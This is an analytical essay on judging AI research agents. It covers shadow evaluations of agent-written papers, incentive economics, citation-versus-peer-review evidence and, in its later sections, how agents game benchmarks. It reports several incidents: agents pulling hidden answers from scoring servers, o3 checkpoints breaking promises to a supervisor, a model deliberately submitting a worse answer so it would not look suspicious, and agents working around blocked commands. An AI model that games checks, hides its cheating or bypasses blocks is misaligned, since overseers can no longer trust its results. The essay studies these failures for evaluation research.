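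One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough to pass the workshop's average threshold, but the other two fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed beforehand. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the developer's own announcement, notes that the organisers therefore never made a final decision and could in theory have rejected it. The organisers later told the team they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

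This result is hard to interpret. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, against 32% for the main conference. Even if each of the three papers had only a 30% chance of acceptance, independently of the others, at least one would have been accepted about two times in three. The team said it wanted to know whether the system could produce one acceptable paper, not how often it would. It judged none of the three good enough for the main conference. Zochi, a system made by Intology, achieved a stronger result under blind review when it had a paper accepted at the main ACL 2025 conference, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

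Kirgis and colleagues distrust blind review mainly because of who the reviewers are. Submissions have grown so fast that conferences often assign papers to people who are inexperienced or work on other topics, and acceptance depends partly on luck. Reviewers have a few hours for each paper, and NeurIPS does not expect them to verify every line. Two reviewers let the AI Scientist team publish their comments, and one of them reported a confidence of 2 out of 5, which on the workshop's scale means they had quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper.

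The AI Scientist team's own inspection found several problems that neither of the two published reviews mentions. About 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, which could make the results unreliable. One figure contradicted the paper's claims, and a reported accuracy of 100% came largely from an easy task. The team still considered the paper a borderline accept for a workshop. A short script could have measured the overlap, so this example supports checking the code at least as much as choosing better experts.

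Shadow evaluations are not blind, but they allow closer scrutiny. They also make it harder to hide failures, because the organisers choose the question in advance and report the grade whatever it is.

### Two questions and their graders

The obvious weakness is the small sample of two questions and five runs, including two pilots and a later check with another model. The failures were consistent, but two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail or how they would do on less demanding research. Adding more papers is difficult because each one needs authors willing to spend days on the work. Kirgis and colleagues present the results as early evidence, which seems right.

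The graders are a harder problem. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas derived from their own papers and favoured those that resembled their own. This gives some reason to worry that the graders did the same. Africa's review may show a trace of this tendency. In an aside that he said he would leave out of a real review, he complained that the agent "basically misses the point of our paper".

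This bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, though. Both reviewers said the agents' first hypotheses were close to their own early ideas, so a preference for the familiar should have helped the agents at first. The main objections, such as the circular measure and the leap from a few failed signals to a general claim, don't depend on how the reviewers would have answered the question. The AI reviewers, which had no competing paper to defend, raised many of the same points. Bias might have lowered a score from 3 to 2, but it probably didn't turn an acceptance into a rejection. It would matter much more for a good paper that took an unfamiliar approach, and neither run produced one.

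Other critics blame the agents' setup. Cong Lu, one of the AI Scientist's creators, thought the agents had too few guardrails, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story. Lu said a stricter harness (the software that controls what an agent does and when), like the AI Scientist's, would easily have fixed some of the failures.

That is plausible for some of them. The AI Scientist moves through four fixed stages, keeps several lines of experiment open at once, and suggests more complex experiments if the current ones finish too quickly. It also checks its paper against a target length. These features address wasted time, dead ends and overlong papers, but do less to improve judgement. The paper that passed workshop review also relied on synthetic data and short, simple tasks, and both the reviewers and the team asked for broader experiments.

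Sayash Kapoor, who co-led the shadow evaluations, replied that the team had tried to give the agents a fair chance and had extended their deadline. It had deliberately avoided tailoring the setup to either question. After the pilot runs, it had also asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the setup, but Fable made sweeping changes based on single examples and didn't fix the underlying problems. The OpenClaw bug is still a fair complaint, because it forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this changed the outcome, because the two runs failed in similar ways despite the different number of restarts.

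To test the objection more directly, the team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own program for running the model. Whenever the agent stopped early, a second copy of the model reviewed the paper and sent it back to work. The agent no longer underspent, but it still planned poorly. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing the paper. It did find a real dataset in which the data had shifted, which the first agent had mostly failed to do. But its experiments were again too small, and the team found no novel contribution in the paper. Using a different model and harness therefore changed some of the problems, but the research was still weak.

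The team's verdict that the agents failed is more secure than its explanation of why. Some of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they say these doubts could have affected both the study's design and their reading of the logs. Their co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or got stuck on an early belief, so experts can agree that a paper is bad but still disagree about what the agent needs to learn.

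*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* provides similar evidence. It describes four attempts at autonomous research, three of which failed. Its agents also lost track of context and showed weak scientific taste. Unlike the agents in the shadow evaluations, they tended to declare success when they had obviously failed.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) reached a similar verdict using a countable outcome. They asked agents to invent a training technique that would match the gains from a recent human paper the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of those gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. A grader's preference for familiar approaches could not have lowered that figure. Open-ended research can therefore sometimes be scored against what a human team achieved on the same problem, when the human contribution is a measurable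 improvement. The Personas paper instead offers a way of understanding models, and there is no obvious way to measure how an agent's understanding compares with it.

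## What the assessment of human research shows about counts and judgement

Employers and research funders had to choose between counts and judgement long before AI agents wrote papers. Economists have studied what happens when an employer pays for the part of a job that is easy to measure, and funders and conferences have tried both methods of assessing scientists.

### Paying for measurable work

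*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over teachers' pay. Supporters of bonuses for high test scores expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right even if the tests are accurate and teachers respond strongly to money. They also mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her students the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her rating.

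In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. A bonus for a measured task makes the worker try harder at it, but it can draw effort away from the other tasks.

Suppose a researcher spends *a* hours a week on experiments that raise a benchmark score and *b* hours checking whether the gains are real. The employer can see the score but not the checking. The researcher enjoys both kinds of work up to a point, but each hour on one makes the other more tiring. This formula for the personal cost of the work fits that description:

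cost = ½(a² + b² + ab) − 15(a + b)

The employer pays a bonus of *r* for each hour's worth of progress on the benchmark, so the researcher chooses the hours that make r × a minus the cost as large as possible. The solution is:

a = 10 + 4r/3 and b = 10 − 2r/3

Let the research be worth a × b, which makes it worthless if nobody runs experiments or nobody checks them.

| Bonus | Hours on experiments | Hours on checking | Value of the research |
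|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 | 112 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 108 |
| 9 | 22 | 4 | 88 |
| 15 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps because the researcher works longer and still does most of the checking. Larger bonuses do harm, and the largest makes the research worthless. The benchmark score in the table rises with each increase in the bonus, so an employer who looked only at the score would choose the largest bonus.

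The harm depends on the two tasks competing for attention. If running experiments made checking easier, a bonus for experiments would increase both.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's main case, the worker finds an hour on one task exactly as burdensome as an hour on the other, so any bonus, however small, moves all the effort to the measured task. They prove that if the neglected task is essential, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. They use this to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common. A builder in a hurry would skimp on care and helpful advice, which a homeowner can't easily measure. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, and their contracts often reward punctuality.

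Another option under the model is to split the job, so that one person does the measurable tasks for strong bonuses and another does the rest for a fixed wage. Chen and colleagues proposed a similar split, with agents searching for methods and people choosing the benchmarks. Employers can also restrict what a worker may do instead of changing the rewards, much as the code monitor in the August study banned whole classes of method.

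### When a count and an opinion work together

Many firms add a manager's opinion to the count. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) studies when this works. Paying people on the count alone can lead them to manipulate it. According to a 1993 working paper version, division managers at the food company H.J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, so they manipulated the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance. Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment, pays its workers by the piece, but in a typical year half of a worker's pay is a bonus based on managers' assessments of cooperation, innovation, dependability and other qualities.

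In the model, the right weight for the count depends on how erratically it tracks the worker's real contribution:

weight on the count = (1 − weight on judgement) / (1 + v)

Here *v* is a variance that is 0 if effort always moves the count and the real contribution together, and grows as effort increasingly moves one without the other. At v = 0, the count gets all the weight not given to judgement. At v = 1 it gets half of that weight, and at v = 3 a quarter.

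The weight on judgement has a limit of its own. A court can enforce a bonus for reaching a number, but not a bonus for good work in a manager's opinion. The manager could always call the work poor and keep the money. Workers will therefore trust the promise only if breaking it would cost the firm more than the bonus:

(V − F) / i ≥ D

V is the firm's yearly profit if it keeps its word, F is the yearly profit it would fall back on if it didn't, *i* is its discount rate and D is the bonus.

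Suppose a firm promises a bonus of 100 based on its judgement of a worker's performance, and the discount rate is 10%. If the firm earns 65 a year using both this bonus and pay based on a count, but would earn 50 with the count alone, breaking the promise would cost it 15/0.1, or 150. That is more than the bonus, so workers can trust the promise. Now suppose the count improves, so that the firm would earn 67 with both and 60 with the count alone. Breaking the promise would then cost only 7/0.1, or 70, which is less than the bonus, so workers stop believing the promise and the firm can no longer use judgement to set pay.

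The opposite can happen when the firm could not stay in business by paying on the count alone. A firm that broke its promise would then have to close, so F is 0. If it earned 8 a year from judgement alone, keeping the promise would be worth only 80, and a bonus of 100 would not be credible. Adding a weak count that raised profit to 12 a year would make keeping the promise worth 120, so the bonus would be credible. Baker and colleagues find that in some cases neither kind of pay is profitable alone but a combination is.

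They also consider managers who use judgement to decide how much a count should matter in a particular case. Experts do something similar when they notice that a high score came from a quirk of one dataset.

### Citations and peer review in Britain

British universities submit publications to the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment in which expert panels grade each one from one star to four. The grades affect how much funding universities receive. In 2017–18, a four-star publication from the 2014 exercise brought in roughly £10,000 a year.

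*The Metric Tide* (Wilsdon, 2015), the report of an independent review, considered whether citation counts and other metrics could replace the panels. It concluded that metrics "should support, not supplant, expert judgement". It also warned that people can game some metrics, and that adding metrics without cutting back on peer review would increase the total workload.

*The Metric Tide* (2015), a supplement by England's higher education funding council (HEFCE), compared the panels' grades with 15 indicators for 149,670 publications. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. No indicator had an overall correlation above 0.34, and the plain citation count had one of 0.25.

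Citation counts matched reviewers' ratings more closely for older papers because those papers had more time to collect citations. The correlation was 0.38 for papers from 2008 but only 0.15 for those from 2013. People judging AI agents need a verdict in days, so this is a serious drawback for them. Even for the 2008 papers, a cut-off of 41 citations worked poorly. Only about half of the papers above it had four stars, and it missed about half of the four-star papers.

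Results also varied by field. The correlation was 0.68 for 2008 papers in clinical medicine but slightly negative in philosophy. HEFCE could find metrics for only 17% of the work submitted in classics.

Traag and Waltman (2018), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*, objected that the REF exists to assess institutions, not single papers. For each institution, they compared the share of papers that earned four stars with the share that were among the 10% most cited in their field and year. The correlation was 0.86 in physics and also above 0.8 in economics, clinical medicine, chemistry and public health.

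Agreement is higher for institutions because errors on single papers partly cancel. If a count is off by about 20 points on each paper, in a random direction, its average over 100 papers is off by only about 2. But errors in the same direction don't cancel. Under the citation measure, Oxford would have had 22% fewer four-star physics papers and Aberystwyth 255% more, well outside the range that Traag and Waltman expected from noise in the panels' grades.

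Some earlier studies had found even higher correlations, partly because they compared totals. A large university has more citations and more four-star papers than a small one, even if the two measures disagree about quality. In mathematics, the correlation was 0.96 for totals but only 0.39 for shares. Traag and Waltman therefore preferred to measure how much an institution's result would change if citations replaced peer review. In physics, the share of four-star papers would typically change by about three percentage points, and their number by 12%. In biology, the number would change by 32%, although the correlation between totals was 0.98.

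Whether a 12% change is large depends on how much a second panel would have differed from the first. Nobody had graded the REF papers twice, so Traag and Waltman simulated a second panel under two assumptions about noise. In physics, the count differed from the real panel about as much as a second panel might have, at least under the noisier assumption, so the result depends on how realistic that assumption is.

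Traag and Waltman still did not recommend replacing the panels. The 2014 exercise cost an estimated £246 million, but only £19 million of that was for panellists' time, and universities spent most of the rest preparing their submissions. Their main worry was that scientists would start pursuing citations instead of good research. The correlations they reported come from an exercise in which panels set the grades, so we can't infer from them how well citations would track quality once money depended on citations.

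For AI research, the British evidence supports using a count to track the average quality of many papers, but not to decide whether to believe a particular one. Even the averages could mislead, because agents running on the same model may make the same mistakes.

### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS has measured how consistently separate committees judge the same papers, which the REF did not. In 2014 and 2021, the conference sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who ran the first experiment, revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

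| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Two committees that each accepted 22.7% of papers at random would disagree on 35.1% of them (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The real committees disagreed less often, but not by a wide margin. In the 2021 figure, 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews count as agreements. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%.

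Many of the disputed papers were borderline. When the 2021 organisers showed committee members the other committee's reviews, members said in 48% of the responses that the paper could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee was right. In some cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed.

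The committees agreed least about the best papers. In 2021, one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentation and the other 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that choosing these papers also involves guessing what will interest a broad audience. Even so, they expect a more selective conference to make more arbitrary decisions.

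Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to differences of opinion. They split each reviewer's score into the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After they corrected for leniency, shared quality and personal opinion each accounted for about half of the variation. Adding reviewers reduces the inconsistency, but each extra reviewer reduces it by less.

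They then checked the scores against seven years of citations. They found no significant correlation among 414 accepted papers, and a weak but real correlation of 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. They conclude that reviewers were good at spotting poor papers and bad at spotting good ones. That conclusion may be a little harsh, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes any correlation harder to find. But one rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

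Cortes and Lawrence also warn against treating consistency as proof of correctness. Two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly. But a count that leaves out something important will lead to the same mistake every time. If reviewers are going to make mistakes, it may be better for them to make different ones, so that no kind of paper is always rejected.

### TastyBench and the speed of citation

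*TastyBench*, an early-stage project, tested AI models' research taste using "citation velocity", the rate at which a paper gathers citations. The researchers measured it as the slope of a straight line fitted to each paper's citations over its first 15 months. They reasoned that other researchers quickly cite work that helps them make progress, and that citation velocity can be measured without an expert.

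The researchers started with 200 papers from early 2024 on training language models by reinforcement learning, and kept the 38 that proposed new algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning. One model summarised the idea behind each paper without its results. A second model compared the ideas in pairs and chose which project in each pair to pursue, and the researchers turned these choices into a ranking. The second model's taste score was the correlation between this ranking and the papers' ranking by citation velocity.

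Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and some weaker models all did about equally badly, even when told that only citation velocity mattered. Longer summaries of the methods barely helped. Gemini reached 0.525 when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often hint at the results. The researchers concluded that these 2025 models did not have superhuman taste, but declined to say it was worse than a person's.

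They had good reasons for this caution. Citation velocity might reflect a team's computing budget or fame more than the quality of its idea, and it was closely tied to a paper's total citations. Every paper in the sample had at least 20 citations, so the test couldn't show whether a model would recognise an idea that would fail. The researchers also had no human scores for comparison. This is a serious gap because the NeurIPS reviewers' scores did not predict citations among accepted papers either, even though those reviewers had read the whole paper. A low score on this test might show only that citations are hard to predict.

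### Where AI agents differ from scientists

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a fixed wage works because people do some work willingly and follow the employer's wishes when they don't mind which task they do. Training by reward has no equivalent of a fixed wage, because the reward shapes what the agent tends to do. A scientist who neglects checking to earn a bonus still knows how to check and may return to it when the bonus ends, whereas an agent whose training rewarded benchmark gains and never rewarded checking may neglect checking in every later project. The nearest thing to a fixed wage is to give a trained agent a question and no score to raise, as Kirgis and colleagues did, but the agent's habits still depend on its earlier training.

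Agents also produce far more papers than scientists do. In the 2021 experiment, a paper that one committee had rejected had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. That chance helps a scientist with two or three such papers a year very little, but a developer with 100 could expect about 15 acceptances. This assumes that the agents' papers are as good as the typical rejected submission, which the two papers in the shadow evaluations probably were not. Even at lower odds, a developer could announce only the acceptances, as Kirgis and colleagues warn.

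However, cheap labour eases the problem of divided attention. A laboratory that wants more checking can run a second agent to do it. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend this kind of split for jobs with both measurable and unmeasurable parts. The second agent is less useful if it runs on the same model and misses the same errors.

Scientists also have careers to protect. A scientist who fabricates a result risks losing their job and the trust of colleagues for years, which discourages cheating even where nobody is checking. An agent has no career to protect, and although its developer has a reputation to lose, that affects the agent's behaviour only if the developer retrains or replaces it.

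AI agents have no careers, which removes one obstacle to using counts and expert review together. In the model of Baker and colleagues, a good count can drive out judgement because workers stop trusting the firm to pay a discretionary bonus. An agent doesn't need to trust anyone to pay it, so a laboratory can improve its counts without making expert review less credible, though it still has to find the experts and pay for their time.

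## How agents game the counts, and whether it can be caught

A better count helps only if higher scores still mean better research once agents are trying to raise them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a score can mislead, which often occur together. The winning method may have been lucky (regressional), the score may stop tracking quality when agents push it far enough (extremal), someone may change the score without improving what it measures, as a teacher does by altering students' grades (causal), or an agent may deliberately exploit a weakness in the scoring (adversarial).

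### Luck

Choosing the highest score also means choosing a large random error. If the error in the earlier example of 150 equally good methods had a standard deviation of 3 points instead of 2, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average. Any one method would have about one chance in 200 of scoring at least 7.8 points too high, but the chance that at least one of the 150 did so would be about even.

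The overestimate grows slowly with the number of attempts. The best of ten methods looks about 5 points better than it is, and the best of 1,601, the number in the August study, looks about 10 points better. Measuring each of the 150 methods four times and averaging the results halves the error, which cuts the overestimate to about 4 points.

Real methods do differ in quality. If true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top scorer of 150 would score about 11 points above average, and about half of that lead would be real. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes this as the easiest Goodhart effect to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy the scores are can discount the winner's lead.

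*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) presents a task on which only luck or cheating can produce a good score. Each correct answer is a coin flip unrelated to the data. On the smallest version, which has 20 test questions, the best of 150 random guessers would get about 16 right, or nearly 80%. An honest agent should report that the data don't predict the answers.

### Pressure and incentives

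Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. Its readings may track wind damage well on ordinary days and badly in a hurricane. Similarly, a benchmark may separate good methods from bad ones among those that people normally try, but fail to do so among the strange ones that score highest after hundreds of hours of search.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that how much damage this does depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose one method in 1,000 triggers a bug that adds 50 points to its score. A team has a 1% chance of hitting the bug if it tries ten methods, and an 80% chance if it tries 1,601. A method that triggers the bug will probably get the top score, however bad the method is. The paper distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which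 further optimisation is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal.

Incentives can also create gaming where there was none. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss the "cobra effect", named after a story that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people started breeding them. The reward alone gave people a reason to breed cobras, and an instruction to raise a score similarly can give an agent a reason to game it.

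### The April weak-to-strong study

Wen and colleagues ran into all of these problems while getting an impressive result. Their weak teacher model had half a billion parameters, and the student had four billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning methods from earlier research, and the best method recovered 23% of the performance gap, a PGR of 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 after five more days. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, the humans' best method would have brought the student to 64.6% and the agents' to 79.4%.

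The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The comparison with two people favors the agents, who had more time and were free to invent new methods. The two people tuned existing methods for a week, which comes to about 112 hours if each worked eight hours a day.

Wen and colleagues then tested two of the agents' methods on checking mathematics answers and computer code. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. Anthropic reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

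The team also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. This shows that one good idea failed to transfer, but it is little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. Anthropic's summary describes the idea as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The team also tried only a simple way of reading the model's preferences. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* therefore went too far in reporting that the results "vanished in production".

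The agents gamed the task in several ways. Some found accidental patterns in the data that revealed the answers. Some trained many copies of a model and kept the one that scored best by luck. Others extracted hidden answers from the scoring server, or found the answers to coding questions without using the teacher or the student. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully.

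Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the gamed entries, but it is hard to know how much of the 0.97 came from repeated scoring on the same test. The 0.94 on mathematics is better evidence, because the agents developed the method on a different task and could not fit it to the mathematics questions.

### Training to please the grader

A model can learn its grader's quirks during training. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), retells a case in which OpenAI built an automatic grader to encourage a "nerdy" personality. The grader happened to give higher marks to replies that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning them.

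A model could learn these habits without knowing that a grader exists. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models also learn to work out what the grader wants and do that instead of what their users or developers want. This is hard to measure because both motives produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended. Telling the model about a conflict in its instructions doesn't work well, since a capable model may recognise the test and give the answer that looks best.

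The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. The documents described only the preferences and gave no examples of a model acting on them that the copies could imitate. Any difference in the copies' behaviour would therefore show how much each party's preferences influenced the model.

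They applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run for capability that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
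|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke the promise nearly as often before it read any documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. But it became honest when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership did not. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

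Højmark and colleagues also tested whether later checkpoints absorb documents better in general. They used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, and set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law against one another in pairs. Over training, the model sided increasingly with the grader, but its choices between the other three changed comparatively little, so a general increase in suggestibility is an unlikely explanation.

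The effect was also larger in a model that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that passed coding tests by tampering with them. On short programming tasks, changing which of two coding styles the grader supposedly preferred shifted the original model's choices by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86.

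The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the models in ways that nobody checked. But the result fits what we would expect from training by reward, because guessing what the grader wants raises the reward on almost every task.

The same reasoning applies to human graders. Højmark and colleagues tested only beliefs about automatic graders, but if experts' marks supply the reward, an agent has just as much reason to learn what experts like. Rogero's review includes an early example in which a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball instead hovered in front of it, which fooled the person watching. Replacing an automatic score with a reviewer therefore changes what the agent has to satisfy, but may not weaken its tendency to aim for whatever earns a good grade.

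### How common gaming is

Most of the recent figures come from coding, where cheating is easiest to identify. Rogero's review supplies three of these four, and Prasad and colleagues the other:

| Setting | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of MirrorCode, a coding benchmark | Attempts in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the test | About 80% |
| SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark | Successful solutions by Claude Opus 4.8 that retrieved a known answer | 63% |
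| BAITBENCH, small machine learning projects | Runs by seven agents that judges classed as gaming | 57.1% |
| Real coding sessions with users | Severe cases of overstating success or weakening oversight | Nearly 2% |

The MirrorCode figure comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. These rates shouldn't be averaged, because they measure different things. The first three come from tests that left a way to cheat, and the last excludes milder misconduct. They do show that agents often take an easy shortcut when they have one.

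BAITBENCH is the closest of these to research. In one of its tasks, the same people or devices appear in both the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up their past results instead of learning to predict. This trick fails on a hidden test with new people or devices. Agents gamed this task in 82.5% of runs, but gamed the coin-flip task in only 16.3%. Individual agents' gaming rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often ran no experiments, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

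The 57.1% includes runs where ordinary optimisation happened to end up relying on the shortcut, so it may overstate deliberate gaming. Half of the runs contained no warning against such shortcuts, and the agents' instructions told them to get the best score they could. But for six of the seven agents, another AI judge found signs in at least 88% of gamed runs that the agent had recognised the shortcut. An explicit rule against shortcuts reduced gaming by only 6.2 points on average. GPT-5.4's gaming rate fell by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose slightly. In 2025, METR similarly found that a model gamed a task 80% of the time whether or not the prompt asked it not to cheat.

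It isn't clear whether stronger models game more. Rogero cites two studies in which they generally did, though each found one model family that was an exception. *SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite on long coding tasks. Stronger models had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, but even the strongest had one. This may be partly because stronger models can solve more tasks honestly. Another study in Rogero's review found that models behaving well on standard tasks may start gaming on harder versions.

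The evidence for a link with reinforcement learning looks somewhat stronger. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites a comparison in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited weaknesses in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The comparison covers only one family of models on one benchmark, but it agrees with the trend in the o3 checkpoints.

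### What held-out tests catch

Defenders of counting can reply that people do catch gaming. Anthropic caught it in April, and the safeguards in the August study flagged 2.4% of methods. A held-out test works especially well against luck, because a lucky method is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. The illusory 8 points disappear when the winner is tested on new questions.

Testing on hidden data also exposes many shortcuts. On the prediction tasks in BAITBENCH, every solution that the judges classed as gaming did worse on the hidden data, and the typical drop was more than 80 times as large as for the other solutions. The judges could see the hidden results when they decided, which partly explains this pattern, but the difference is large enough to show that a fresh test can clearly separate the two groups.

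Hidden scores may even produce agents that game less. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Weco AI that rewrites the code of its own research agent. Each version of the agent works towards a public score, but the system keeps a rewrite only if the agent scores better on private data. Over eight days it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven.

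The team then tested the agents on a different kind of task, speeding up small pieces of code that run on graphics processors. It counted a case as gaming when the speed-up on an isolated test didn't carry over to training a real model. The rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, or from 21 to 12 of only 38 cases. The rate was 39% for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The team can't say which rewrites caused the drop. One rewrite repaired a faulty scoring script that it could have exploited. Another added a rule against choosing lucky results, but the rule never changed which result the agent chose.

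A test set is no longer held out once people use it to choose between versions of an agent. Weco's system compared 100 versions of its agent on the private data, so it also selected for luck on that data. This is why the team also reported results on four outside benchmarks. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a system can adopt a false improvement because of a single noisy comparison, and that every later rewrite then builds on it.

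Held-out tests can also share the weakness that an agent exploits. In the April study, the mathematics and coding tests included questions that differed in kind or difficulty from those in training. Methods that exploited accidental patterns still did well on them, presumably because the same patterns appeared in both the training and test questions. Wen and colleagues recommend entirely new datasets for this reason.

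Small cheats are also hard to see, because random error can hide them. Suppose an agent inflates its public score by 4 points, and both the public and the held-out test have a random error of 3 points. Even without cheating, the two scores would typically differ by about 4 points, and the best of 150 attempts would score about 8 points lower on the held-out test. So one comparison can't reveal the cheat. The average gap across 100 of the agent's results probably could, because its random error would be less than half a point. That average has to include losing results, so an audit of winners alone can't provide it.

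### Agents that try to stay hidden

Monitors look for gaming in what an agent does and writes, and they can be quite consistent. Two AI judges in BAITBENCH agreed on 93.6% of runs, and a third, from a different developer, found almost the same overall rate of gaming. But these judges were told which shortcut each task contained and could see the hidden scores. A monitor on a real project may have neither kind of information. Even the researchers who designed the task in the April study failed to predict any of the tricks.

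Many monitors rely on agents writing down what they plan to do. In one benchmark that Rogero cites, 72% of gaming episodes included an explicit justification, so a monitor would have to recognise the other 28% from actions alone. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Thinking about a grader isn't cheating, but the August study's monitor depended on this same model writing down its plans.

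At least one model has already tried to avoid suspicion. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos, also cited by Højmark and colleagues, the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A reviewer looking for implausibly high scores would have missed it. A monitor could catch it because the model explained itself in its reasoning. Without that explanation, the remaining evidence would have been the record of its access to the answers, which is a good reason to keep such records where agents can't alter them.

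Blocking one route to the answers may also lead an agent to look for another. When researchers at Qwen, a Chinese AI developer, blocked commands that agents were using to find answers online, the agents tried different commands. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking. That attack was conspicuous, but it shows that agents may look for answers well beyond the test that people are guarding.

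The reply that gaming can be detected is therefore only partly convincing. Fresh tests and monitors catch a lot of gaming by today's agents, many of which describe what they are doing. But the number of cases caught is only a minimum for the total, because nobody can count the ones that went unnoticed. Researchers can measure how many cases a monitor misses by planting known shortcuts, as BAITBENCH does, but only for agents that behave in the test as they would elsewhere.

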